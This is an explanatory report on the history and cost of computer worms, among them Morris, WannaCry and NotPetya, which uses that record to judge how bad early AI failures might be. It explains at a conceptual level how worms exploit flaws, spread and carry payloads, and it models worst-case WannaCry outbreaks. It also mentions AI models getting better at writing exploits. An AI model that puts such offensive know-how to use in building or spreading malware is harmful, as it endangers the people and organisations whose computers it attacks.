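# Why no computer worm has caused a catastrophe, and what that says about early AI failures

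## What a computer worm is and the question its history raises

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another without the attacker breaking into each machine separately. The first to disrupt the internet appeared in November 1988, and some later ones reached tens of millions of computers. The costliest did billions of dollars in damage, but none has caused trillions in losses or killed large numbers of people. The reasons matter for judging how badly the early failures of AI systems might go, because worms are among the few programs that have already spread around the world outside their authors' control.

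A worm runs on its own, whereas a virus attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program does. This usual distinction comes from *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, by the Purdue University computer scientist Eugene Spafford. But many early worms travelled as email attachments and did nothing until someone opened them. Spafford would class some of these as Trojan horses, which are harmful programs that people run because they mistake them for something else. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), still counts them as worms.

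### The parts of a worm

Most worms get into a machine through an exploit, which is code that uses a mistake in the software's design or programming to take control of a computer. Once the vendor learns of such a flaw, it can issue a patch, a software update that fixes it, but the patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a flaw the vendor does not yet know about, so no patch exists and even diligent owners are exposed. Halstead and Righetti reserve the term "elite exploit" for the most powerful kind of exploit, which needs no action by the user, lets the attacker run code remotely with at least an administrator's powers, and works on more than 10 million systems.

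A worm's spreading mechanism finds new machines and sends them a copy of the worm. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes several ways of finding targets. A worm can try random network addresses, read the addresses stored on a machine it has infected, or carry a list its author prepared in advance. The design of this mechanism largely determines how fast the worm spreads. Code Red, a 2001 worm that attacked Microsoft web servers, took about twelve hours to spread through the vulnerable machines because its scanning routine lost time waiting for connections. Weaver and colleagues estimate that a scanner limited only by bandwidth would have done the same in under fifteen minutes.

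A worm's payload is the part that acts on the infected machine. A wiper erases data. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files and demands money for the key needed to read them. Halstead and Righetti call a worm that wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on many machines a data-damaging worm. Other payloads leave the data alone and add the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers whose controller can send spam or flood a website with traffic until it fails (a denial-of-service attack). A worm can also have no payload.

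Attackers can change one part of a worm without rewriting the others. The Slapper worm, for example, reused the code of an earlier worm, Scalper, with a new exploit. For the same reason, a worm that spreads extremely well may do almost nothing to the computers it infects, but a small edit can make it harmful.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell, began writing his worm in October 1988 and released it on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide its origin. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and government laboratories. According to the Second Circuit's ruling upholding his conviction, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how weak network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely while using so little computing time that nobody would notice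 it.

The worm had four ways into a machine. It exploited a flaw in sendmail, the program that handled email on many Unix computers, and another in the "finger" service, which gave out information about users. It also used arrangements that let users of one computer into another without a password. Finally, it guessed passwords, starting with the user's own name, then trying a built-in list of 432 words and then the machine's spelling dictionary. Some sites told Spafford that this guessing quickly revealed more than half their passwords.

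Morris expected that several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so he had each arriving copy check whether another was already there. An administrator could have defeated that check by programming a computer to answer falsely that it already had the worm, so Morris made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would run the check. Infected machines kept trying to reinfect their neighbours, so even one in seven produced many copies. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell alone in a single night. At one in seven, that many successful contacts would have left about 32 copies running.

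Spafford, who worked from the decompiled code, describes a slightly different rule, in which one copy in seven permanently skipped the check and so never shut itself down. He also found that a copy due to quit kept cracking passwords for a while first, and that the check could fail on an overloaded machine, so congestion helped copies accumulate. The load on the University of Utah's main gateway, normally below 10, soon reached 100.

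Morris's motive is less certain than the court's summary suggests. He refused to talk to the commission that Cornell set up, so its members could only guess at the "unfocused intellectual meanderings of a hacker", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*. The code is better evidence of his intent. It had no instructions for damaging a computer or its data, although Morris clearly had the skill to add some, and no way to stop the worm once it was loose. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, infers from the design that the program was supposed to be everywhere and unnoticed, which fits both facts. The loader had room for up to twenty files but carried only three, and some people suspected that Morris planned a fuller version. Spafford allows that twenty may simply have been a generous limit.

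Spafford cites estimates that the worm affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10 percent of the internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts the number at "reportedly" up to 6,000.

University programmers did most of the work to stop the worm. By 5 a.m. on 3 November, a group at Berkeley had worked out interim measures, including a first patch for sendmail. That left the finger flaw open, and in the afternoon staff at Purdue found the worm back on machines they had already patched. That evening Berkeley sent out patches for both flaws, and the Purdue staff discovered that creating a directory with a particular name was enough to block infection. The fixes were hard to share because the worm had clogged the network and some sites had disconnected for safety. Morris had phoned a friend at Harvard, who at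 3:34 a.m. anonymously posted instructions for killing the worm, but the message took more than a day to get through. Most sites were still clean after two days. A review meeting at the National Computer Security Center attributed the quick recovery almost entirely to informal contacts among Unix experts, because no formal system for such emergencies existed.

GAO concluded that the Morris worm had apparently done no permanent damage, but that a few changes to the program could have made the damage widespread. The worm had been running on many machines for hours before anyone had a working remedy, which was enough time to erase files. The defenders kept the disruption short, but the data survived mainly because Morris had not written code to destroy it.

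### Major worms, 1988 to 2017

The figures below for the Morris worm come from Spafford. The rest come from Halstead and Righetti, who drew on a dataset compiled by Tom Johansmeyer.

| Worm | Year | Machines infected | Payload | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 1988 | 3,000–6,000 | None | Graduate student |
| Melissa | 1999 | About 100,000 | None; heavy network traffic | Lone hacker |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | About 50 million | Corrupted documents; a later variant wiped hard drives | Lone hacker |
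| Code Red | 2001 | About 360,000 | Defaced websites; denial-of-service attacks | Unknown |
| SQL Slammer | 2003 | More than 75,000 | None; heavy network traffic | Probably a lone hacker |
| Sasser | 2004 | 500,000–1 million | None; heavy network traffic | Lone hacker |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | 1–50 million | Botnet | Criminal group |
| Conficker | 2008 | About 10 million | Botnet, never used for a major attack | Criminal group |
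| WannaCry | 2017 | About 230,000 | Ransomware | State (North Korea) |
| NotPetya | 2017 | About 670,000 | Encrypted files | State (Russia) |

These counts are rough, and those for Storm Worm span a fiftyfold range. The dataset includes only attacks that a public source claimed caused more than $800 million in damage, so it doesn't show how many smaller worms there were. Halstead and Righetti leave out Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, because they doubt it cost that much.

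The number of machines a worm infects is a poor guide to the harm it does. ILOVEYOU reached about 75 times as many computers as NotPetya, yet Halstead and Righetti consider NotPetya perhaps the most economically damaging worm ever.

### A formula for the damage

A simple formula keeps the possible explanations apart:

$$D = N \times M \times H + K$$

Here $D$ is the damage worms do in a year, $N$ the number of serious attempts, $M$ the number of machines an average attempt reaches, $H$ the direct harm per machine, and $K$ the knock-on losses. A serious attempt is the release of a worm that can spread to thousands of machines or more, so $N$ depends on how many people can build such a worm and how many of them would release it.

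In *The Morris Worm*, an essay that shares its title with Orman's article, Christopher Kelty writes that computer-security researchers already think of the risk from a worm as the risk to one computer multiplied by the number of computers affected. He contrasts this with systemic risk, which arises when one system depends on another, as when an electricity grid relies on networked computers, and which no one can calculate by adding up the parts. Losses of that sort belong in $K$. For example, a factory that closes because its supplier's computers are down has lost money even if the worm never infected the factory's own computers.

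Halstead and Righetti break down the same quantity differently. For each class of attacker $i$, from hobbyists to the leading cyber powers, they multiply the probability that the class is able to launch a major data-damaging worm in a given year by the probability that at least one of its members would be willing, which gives $p_i$. The chance of at least one attack is then $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$, and multiplying that by the damage from an attack gives the expected loss. For instance, a 20 percent chance of a $10 billion attack in a given year gives an expected loss of $2 billion a year. They count only the first major attack because it might prompt better defences or inspire imitators, and either would change the odds of a second. Their ability and willingness terms correspond to $N$, while their single damage figure covers $M$, $H$ and $K$ together. Separating those three is useful because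 the explanations for the worm record affect different ones.

Worm writers' motives mainly affect $N$. Someone who can write a destructive worm may never release it if they fear prison or would rather make money than cause damage. Patching lowers $M$ by reducing the number of machines a given exploit can enter. $H$ depends on the payload and on repair. A worm does little harm if it only slows a computer, or if it erases files the owner can restore from a backup by the next morning. Spare capacity and manual fallbacks in the wider economy reduce $K$. These influences overlap, since motives also shape payloads, and good patching makes usable exploits harder to find, which lowers $N$ as well as $M$.

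To use invented round numbers, two attempts a year that each reach 500,000 machines, at $1,000 a machine, would cost $1 billion a year before knock-on losses. A tenfold rise in any one of these factors would bring the cost to $10 billion. Reaching $1 trillion would take a tenfold rise in all three, or very large knock-on losses. We can't tell from a low total alone which factor kept it low, and how far the record applies to anything other than past worms depends on which factor it was.

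No worm's harm has yet passed a stated threshold, and this report calls that record a damage ceiling, although it is not a proven maximum. Does the ceiling suggest that early AI failures will be limited too, or did it depend on conditions that AI could change? One reason for reassurance is that people recovered from worms, even though these were self-directed programs loose on a global network and several did far more than their creators intended. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, might fail on a similarly survivable scale. But the damage may have been limited partly by what human attackers could do. Halstead and Righetti argue that the difficulty of developing elite exploits now keeps less skilled people from launching major worms, and they report that AI models became dramatically better at writing exploits during 2026. Past damage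 is a weak guide to future damage if that difficulty explains most of the ceiling, but a better one if quick repair explains most of it and repair can keep pace with an attacker that adapts.

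## What the worst worms cost, and what counts as a catastrophe

NotPetya, the Russian worm of 2017, probably cost between $3 billion and $17 billion. That is a catastrophe under some current definitions but a thousand times too small under others. The lowest and highest dollar thresholds for such events differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so the claim that no worm has caused a catastrophe means little without a stated threshold.

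### Where people draw the line

The lowest threshold comes from insurance. Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled the dataset behind the earlier table of worms, is a reinsurance broker and a doctoral researcher at the University of Kent. He calls an event a cyber catastrophe if it caused more than $800 million in economic losses and had a significant number of victims. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) explains that he chose $800 million over $1 billion because it let in two more events, and he had only about two dozen. Insurers use the word "catastrophe" for undramatic events too. The United States has about 70 property catastrophes a year, most of them small (Johansmeyer, 2026, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*).

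California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which are AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

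New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher threshold for human harm, at 100 deaths or serious injuries, the trade outlet PYMNTS reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought the act closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds as SB 53, and a fall in a company's share value does not count towards the $1 billion.

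OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models, sets a much higher threshold. It counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

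OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. The company's two dollar thresholds therefore differ by a factor of at least 100.

The insurance scholars Martin Eling, Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco consider a cyber loss significant at 0.2 to 2 percent of the affected economy's GDP, according to Johansmeyer in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*.

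People who study threats to humanity measure catastrophes mainly by the number of deaths. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set no exact threshold, but wrote that an event that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count as a global catastrophe, while one that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion in damage would not. The Forecasting Research Institute used a higher threshold in its 2022 tournament on existential risk: the death of a tenth of humanity within five years.

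| Threshold | People | Money | Did NotPetya cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansmeyer | No limit given | $800 million | Yes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Probably, on money |
| Eling, Elvedi and Falco | No limit given | 0.2–2% of GDP | Perhaps, in Ukraine only |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
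| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million killed | $10 trillion | No |

The "probably" in the second row reflects the word "property". SB 53 covers both tangible and intangible property, so wiped computers and destroyed data would presumably count. Orders that a factory couldn't fill are harder to describe as property, and lost revenue makes up most of the best estimate of NotPetya's cost. (Neither law would have applied in any case, because no AI model was involved.)

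The damage ceiling is most useful at OpenAI's level, because that is the lowest threshold in the table that no worm has crossed on any estimate discussed below. Even the costliest entry in Johansmeyer's data, the 2003 email worm SoBig, comes to $73 billion in 2025 dollars. Cyber losses in the hundreds of billions appear only in hypothetical scenarios. The insurance market Lloyd's of London published one in 2015 in which an attack blacks out the northeastern United States, at a cost of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. In another, from 2023, an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer doubts such predictions because the modellers had so little historical data to extrapolate from.

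### Johansmeyer's dataset

The first version of the dataset contained 21 events since 1998, with combined losses of $310.4 billion in 2023 dollars. In an article for the political science site The Loop, Johansmeyer reported that about 93 percent of these losses occurred between 1998 and 2008, and that 2003 and 2004 accounted for $187.1 billion. He left out attacks on a single company, even expensive ones like the $1.4 billion breach at the credit bureau Equifax.

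Johansmeyer's 2026 revision has 24 events and uses 2025 dollars. Its event-by-event table adds up to about $356 billion, but its summary table by category comes to about $378 billion. In his slides, he rounds the total to about $350 billion.

Six of the 24 entries are not worms. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 happened because a security company accidentally sent its customers a faulty update. Zeus and CryptoLocker did not spread by themselves, and the entries for MOVEit, Change Healthcare and CDK are data thefts or extortion attacks on widely used suppliers. Removing all six lowers the total by only about $11 billion, because the largest figures are for the email worms of the early 2000s.

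Johansmeyer mainly compares cyber losses with natural disasters, which cost $320 billion in 2024, nearly as much in one year as his whole list did in 27. In his slides, he puts the 2024 disasters at $635.8 billion, almost twice as much. That figure would widen the gap, but the discrepancy also shows how loosely people measure disasters. The worst year for cyber losses was 2003, at a little over $130 billion. In 2017, North Korea released WannaCry and Russia released NotPetya within weeks of each other. Johansmeyer puts the combined loss at $16.7 billion, roughly a fifth of what Hurricane Ida cost in 2021.

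He concludes that economies can absorb cyber catastrophes, and that governments would do better to invest in quick recovery than to try to prevent every attack. The comparison with hurricanes supports the claim that economies can absorb losses of the size seen so far, but it isn't evidence of how large a worm's damage could get.

### Where the early figures come from

The totals depend on estimates that nobody can check. Johansmeyer collected 93 of them from 20 sources, eight of which are popular "ten worst viruses" lists. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, his only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and he settled on $1 billion by what he calls "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

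Halstead and Righetti consider most of the early figures unreliable. Many came from consultancies that did not share their methods and may have had reasons to exaggerate. Estimates for the same worm also vary widely. At a US House committee hearing in November 2003, a few months after SoBig spread, speakers and the sources they drew on put its damage anywhere from $500 million to $30 billion.

Melissa, the email worm of 1999, has a similar problem. One of Johansmeyer's sources puts the damage at more than $1 billion without showing any calculation, but the worm's author agreed in a plea deal that it had caused more than $80 million. The plea figure is a minimum, so the true cost may have been higher, but it came out of a criminal case. The FBI published the same $80 million figure, and Johansmeyer discarded it as an outlier. If he had used it, Melissa would have fallen well below the $800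 million cutoff for his list.

The event-by-event total depends more on Mi2g, a London consultancy, than on any other source. Johansmeyer relied on its figures for his estimates of SoBig, Klez and Swen, and its figure for MyDoom supports the one he chose for that worm. Together these four worms account for about $204 billion in 2025 dollars, or 57 percent of the total. Critics at the time accused Mi2g of spreading fear and doubt about cyberterrorism. Johansmeyer suggests that this criticism may be the best sign of the firm's credibility, which is a strange argument. He is more convincing when he notes that its estimates look ordinary by today's standards. But he concedes that Mi2g offered no method, so nobody can tell whether $37 billion for SoBig is roughly right or ten times too high.

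The $37 billion figure for SoBig looks doubtful. The worm infected tens of millions of computers. If it infected 30 million, the figure works out to over $1,200 per computer in 2003 dollars, even though the worm emailed copies of itself and did not erase anything.

Johansmeyer answers that exaggeration strengthens his conclusion, because if the numbers are too high and still look small beside natural disasters, the real losses were even smaller. He told readers of an earlier version that he took the higher estimate where sources disagreed, and Halstead and Righetti explain that he did so partly for this reason. The argument is sound for the overall level of damage.

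Johansmeyer also claims that losses have "declined precipitously", but inflated early figures would make them appear to fall even if nothing had improved. By his numbers, average losses fell from about $42 billion a year in 1998–2004 to about $1.5 billion a year in 2009–2024, a 27-fold drop. If the early figures are ten times too high, the drop is less than threefold.

### NotPetya by two routes

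The evidence for NotPetya is better. Halstead and Righetti found one academic study that both estimates the cost and explains the calculation, a 2023 paper by Crosignani and colleagues. Crosignani's team added up the losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine that the worm had hit directly, and got $1.8 billion, including lost or delayed revenue and repair costs. They then compared the financial results of companies that traded with the eight against those of similar companies that the attack had not touched. Downstream businesses had lost $7.3 billion in revenue relative to the comparison group, an estimate the team called conservative.

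The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. The knock-on losses, $K$ in the previous section's damage formula, were four times the direct harm, so an estimate based only on infected machines would have left out most of the cost.

The $9.1 billion figure could be too high or too low. A company's lost revenue is not always a loss to society, because a rival may have made the sale or the customer may have bought the product a few months later. But the study also left out governments and every company in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. Each infection there probably cost less in dollars, because incomes in Ukraine are lower than in most of the other affected countries. Adjusting for Ukraine's share of infections and its lower incomes, Halstead and Righetti estimate roughly $17 billion. They add that dollars understate the harm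 in Ukraine, because losing a given sum hurts a poorer person more. Overall, they consider damage on the order of $10 billion plausible.

The other method starts with Ukraine, whose finance minister, Oleksandr Danyliuk, put the damage at up to 0.5 percent of GDP, or $560 million. Dividing that by about 500,000 Ukrainian infections gives roughly $1,100 per infection. Halstead and Righetti then scaled this figure by each affected country's GDP per person. Germany's was 17 times Ukraine's in 2017, so they assumed that a German infection cost 17 times as much, or about $19,000. Adding up all the affected countries gives about $2.6 billion worldwide.

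Both inputs are shaky. Johansmeyer tried to trace the 0.5 percent and found that scholars got it from the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who got it from the Ukrainian news site hromadske, which got it from an Associated Press article that no longer seems to be available. Danyliuk apparently offered the number in that article as his "boldest assumption", so it is the upper end of a range whose lower end is unknown. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "all rather arbitrary calculations" in the hromadske piece. The infection count comes from one anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company, who extrapolated from what he had seen while helping large firms recover.

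Johansmeyer thinks the loss in Ukraine could have been as low as $200 million, or about 0.2 percent of GDP. Scaling up that figure in the same way as before would lower the worldwide cost to a little over $900 million, barely enough for NotPetya to count as a catastrophe by his definition.

The study of the eight firms deserves more weight, as Halstead and Righetti also conclude. The Ukrainian route has weak inputs, and it also treats an infected machine abroad as if it belonged to an average workplace in that country. Many of NotPetya's foreign victims were far from average, including the drugmaker Merck, the shipping line Maersk and the delivery company TNT, which had thousands of customers waiting for their goods.

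### WannaCry and the hospitals

No one has made a comparable study of WannaCry. The usual estimate of its losses is $4 billion, from the risk-modelling firm Cyence. CBS News was already reporting on 16 May 2017, four days after the worm appeared, that losses "could reach" that amount, so the figure was a forecast made during the outbreak. Other outlets have repeated it since.

Halstead and Righetti tried to check it in two ways. They first assumed that each WannaCry infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, which they put at $17,000. (Dividing their $10 billion by their 664,000 infections gives about $15,000, but the difference hardly matters here.) For 230,000 infections, that comes to about $4 billion. They treat this as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. NotPetya wiped the whole disk, whereas WannaCry mainly encrypted data files, and some victims could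 break the encryption. But the bound may be too low, since 230,000 is the number of infections in roughly the first eight hours and the final count may have been higher.

Their other check uses the National Health Service in England, one of the best-known victims. In a 2019 study of hospital records, Ghafur and colleagues valued the activity that infected hospitals lost at £5.9 million. The Department of Health and Social Care had estimated the cost at £92 million in 2018. The two figures measure different things. The study covered hospital care but not family doctors, and about £72 million of the department's figure was for restoring computer systems and data in the weeks after the attack.

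Estimating WannaCry's worldwide cost from the NHS's losses takes a lot of guesswork. Halstead and Righetti's best guess this way is about $1 billion, and they have little confidence in it. In a footnote they try a cruder method, which assumes that the world economy lost the same share of its output as the NHS lost of its budget. That gives $4.4 billion to $68 billion, which is almost certainly too high because the NHS was famously hard hit and the method treats it as typical. They settle on $1 billion to $4 billion.

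The NHS attack was also a worm's clearest chance to kill people. Britain's National Audit Office reported an NHS estimate that more than 19,000 appointments had been cancelled, and in five areas patients had to travel further to reach an emergency department. Ghafur's team compared the week of the attack with normal weeks and found that infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day, with planned admissions down 9 percent and emergency admissions down 4 percent. They found no difference in deaths.

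That result rules out a large death toll in the places they looked, but not a small one. They counted deaths in emergency departments and warned that mortality is a crude measure of harm to patients. Someone whose cancer scan was delayed by a month would not show up in the data, and a handful of extra deaths spread over many hospitals would be hard to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation. The finding is fairly reassuring about the "thousands" threshold above, but much less informative about SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

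### Was NotPetya the costliest?

*Wired* called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, which became the standard figure. Halstead and Righetti write that NotPetya and WannaCry may have been the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. For comparison, they cite a review of other large incidents by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The costliest incident in that review was the theft of personnel records from the US government, at $760 million.

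Johansmeyer disagrees. He argues that NotPetya looks enormous only because it was recent and much bigger than anything else in the past decade. Stock markets did not react, and the best-known victims recovered fairly quickly. NotPetya ranks tenth in his 2026 list, behind SoBig, MyDoom, Klez, ILOVEYOU and five others. Its cost of $13 billion in 2025 dollars is below the list's average of $14.8 billion.

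Johansmeyer's ranking depends almost entirely on which estimates he picked. Jonathan Welburn and Aaron Strong of the RAND Corporation put the cost of NotPetya between $3 billion and $57 billion. Johansmeyer rejected both figures as extreme outliers. That left a range of $8 billion to $10 billion, and the $8 billion came from his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. Had he used the $57 billion figure, NotPetya would have come to about $74 billion in 2025 dollars and ranked first instead of SoBig. SoBig would also have lost first place if he had used the lowest estimate from the House hearing, which is $1 billion in today's money.

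Nobody knows which worm cost the most. NotPetya has the strongest claim among worms with published cost calculations, and the estimates that rank other worms above it have no published method. Johansmeyer may still be right that a forgotten email worm did more harm, since losses from tens of millions of slow or disconnected computers can add up to a large sum that no company ever reported.

The dispute affects how close past worms seem to have come to causing "hundreds of billions" in damage. If that range starts at $200 billion, NotPetya, at $10 billion, would have had to do 20 times as much damage to reach it. If SoBig really cost $73 billion in today's money, it would have had to do less than three times as much. The early figures that Johansmeyer uses to play down the danger therefore put past worms closer to the threshold than the figures of those who distrust his data.

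## How much worse WannaCry, NotPetya and other worms could have been

Their creators' mistakes or decisions limited both WannaCry and NotPetya. A worst-case version is the same worm without those mistakes and targeting limits. Insurers call this a downward counterfactual, in which they change some key features of a real event and recalculate the loss, as Gallagher Re's *A History of Near Misses* explains. For WannaCry, the estimates range from $3 billion to almost $4 trillion, depending mostly on how long the worm spreads unchecked and how much each additional infected machine costs.

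### How WannaCry spread and why it stopped

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. It got into Windows computers without anyone clicking on anything, through EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows' network file-sharing system that had leaked from the US National Security Agency a month earlier. The worm installed itself with a second leaked tool, encrypted the machine's data, and then looked for new victims on the local network and at random internet addresses, according to Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*.

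Before doing any damage, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a web domain with a gibberish name, and it shut down if a site answered. At first nobody owned the domain. At about 10 a.m. Eastern time, when the worm had been running for about seven hours, Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic, registered it to monitor the outbreak. He did not yet know that it was a kill switch. Once he had registered it, most new copies shut down before encrypting anything.

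The attackers probably didn't mean to build an off switch. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) presumes that the check was a failed defence against analysts, who run suspicious programs in closed test environments. These environments often answer every web request, so a reply from a nonexistent site would reveal that the worm was being tested. Halstead and Righetti report that Hutchins has also said the code shows signs of an accidental early release. An engineer quoted in IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* said the attackers' "biggest mistake" was launching the worm without owning the domain.

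WannaCry's kill switch could have failed. Several attackers, one of them using the Mirai botnet, flooded its domain with traffic, and Kryptos Logic believes the worm could have resumed its damage if the domain's servers had gone down in the first 48 hours. Some firewalls and internet providers may have blocked the domain, which would have left the machines behind them exposed. About a day into the outbreak, altered copies of WannaCry appeared with new kill-switch domains. Whoever made them could just as easily have removed the domain check.

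Microsoft had also released a patch on 14 March, before WannaCry struck. The risk-modelling firm RMS estimated that the patch protected 85 percent of Windows 8 users, the trade outlet Insurance Times reported. Adylkuzz, a program that mined cryptocurrency on hijacked computers, had been using the same exploit and blocked that entry point after getting in, to keep out other malware. The researcher known as Kafeine suggested that this limited WannaCry's spread, according to IBTimes UK.

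### Why NotPetya burned out

NotPetya started on 27 June 2017 from many places at once. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and sent the worm to its customers as an automatic update. Within a network, it spread using EternalBlue and passwords it collected from infected machines. The passwords meant it could also infect computers patched against EternalBlue.

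However, NotPetya searched only the local network. MalwareTech's *Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017), a post on Hutchins's blog, explains that NotPetya finished scanning before it shut each computer down to encrypt it, an hour after arriving. Hutchins therefore saw little risk of new infections more than an hour after the attack. NotPetya had no remote kill switch, and one would have been useless by the time anybody found it. The antivirus company Avast saw attacks peak and fall off on the same day, and counted about 20,000 in all, compared with 1.5 million for WannaCry (Avast's *Things we have learned about Petna, the Petya-based malware*).

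NotPetya left Ukraine through the internal networks of international companies with offices there, as Palo Alto Networks observed at the time. At the shipping line Maersk, only one computer in the Ukrainian business had M.E.Doc installed. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) records infections in 64 other countries, but a company with no link to Ukraine was at little risk. Halstead and Righetti conclude that NotPetya would have done far more damage if it had also spread between organisations, as WannaCry did.

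### Twelve more hours of WannaCry

Halstead and Righetti start their WannaCry estimate from the 230,000 machines infected when the kill switch took effect. They assume that this number had been doubling every 1.2 hours and would have kept doing so. They also assume that no patch existed, which leaves about 400 million machines open to attack, because WannaCry worked only on Windows 8 and older versions. After another twelve hours, or ten doublings, the worm would have infected about 236 million machines.

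Real growth would have slowed before then, because a worm that has infected much of its pool keeps running into machines it already has. In standard models of epidemics, new infections are proportional to the share of the population that is still uninfected. If no machine recovers, the total follows an S-curve:

$$I(t) = \frac{P}{1 + \left(\frac{P}{I_0} - 1\right)2^{-t/d}}$$

Here $P$ is the pool of 400 million machines, $I_0$ is the 230,000 already infected, $d$ is the initial doubling time of 1.2 hours, and $t$ is the number of extra hours. After twelve extra hours, the formula gives about 148 million infections.

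| Extra hours | Plain doubling | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.4 million | 7.2 million |
| 10 | 74 million | 63 million |
| 12 | 236 million | 148 million |
| 13 | 420 million | 205 million |
| 24 | Far more than the pool | 399 million |

If infections kept doubling, they would exceed the number of vulnerable machines in the thirteenth hour. Halstead and Righetti use an unrounded, slightly faster growth rate and list 444 million infections at that point, more than the number of machines they think were vulnerable. An S-curve keeps infections within that limit and slows the spread, but the worm still infects nearly every vulnerable machine within a day.

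The evidence for the 1.2-hour figure is thin. Halstead and Righetti cite Chernikova and colleagues for exponential growth, but that team fitted its model to 15 runs of WannaCry in a virtual environment and could not observe spread between networks. *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?* (Nguyen, Alain and Francois, 2024) reports a different lab test, in which up to 16 machines were infected within 100 seconds. Growth wasn't exponential, perhaps because there were only 50 machines to infect.

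A rough check against the real outbreak suggests that infections doubled faster than every 1.2 hours. At that rate, they would have multiplied by 57 in seven hours, so WannaCry would have had to start from about 4,000 machines. Hutchins thought it had probably started from a few hundred, which implies that infections doubled about every 45 minutes. If there had been no patch, the worm would have spread faster still, because more of the addresses it tried would have led to a vulnerable machine.

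The number of systems WannaCry hit is uncertain too. Salim Neino, chief executive of Kryptos Logic, told Congress that the worm may have hit 1 to 2 million systems before the kill switch took effect (*Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*, 2017). If so, WannaCry would have needed less time to reach the worst case, but the worst case would have been a smaller multiple of what happened. The pool is about 1,700 times as large as the lower count of 230,000 but only 200 to 400 times as large as Neino's estimate. If WannaCry did $2 billion of damage, scaling that up to the whole pool gives $3.5 trillion from the lower count and $400 billion to $800 billion from Neino's.

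These figures assume that neither the kill switch nor the patch existed. If only the kill switch had been missing, and the patch had protected 85 percent of the whole pool, 60 million machines would have been vulnerable. According to the S-curve, the worm would have reached about 48 million of them in twelve hours. Kryptos Logic also thought it plausible that WannaCry would have infected "tens of millions or higher" without the kill switch.

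The company estimated from traffic to its domain that the kill switch had averted 14 to 16 million infections in two weeks. That count includes repeat infections of the same machines. The worm had also become invisible to its victims because it left their files alone, so many owners had no reason to patch or disconnect. They would surely have acted sooner if it had been encrypting their files.

### Why damage would have grown more slowly than infections

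Halstead and Righetti use a cost of roughly $8,700 per machine in this model, so 148 million infections would cost about $1.3 trillion. They consider this total much too high even with the S-curve, mainly because of how people would have responded and because the cost per machine would have fallen.

During a fast outbreak, administrators unplug computers, block the service the worm is using and install whatever patch exists. Even a partial response makes a large difference to exponential growth. If the response had lengthened the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.4 hours, the worm would have doubled five times in twelve hours instead of ten, and reached about 7 million machines instead of 148 million. According to Kryptos Logic, most organisations had begun to lock down their networks by the time the altered copies of WannaCry came out. Halstead and Righetti think the defenders' response makes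 damage above $200 billion less plausible.

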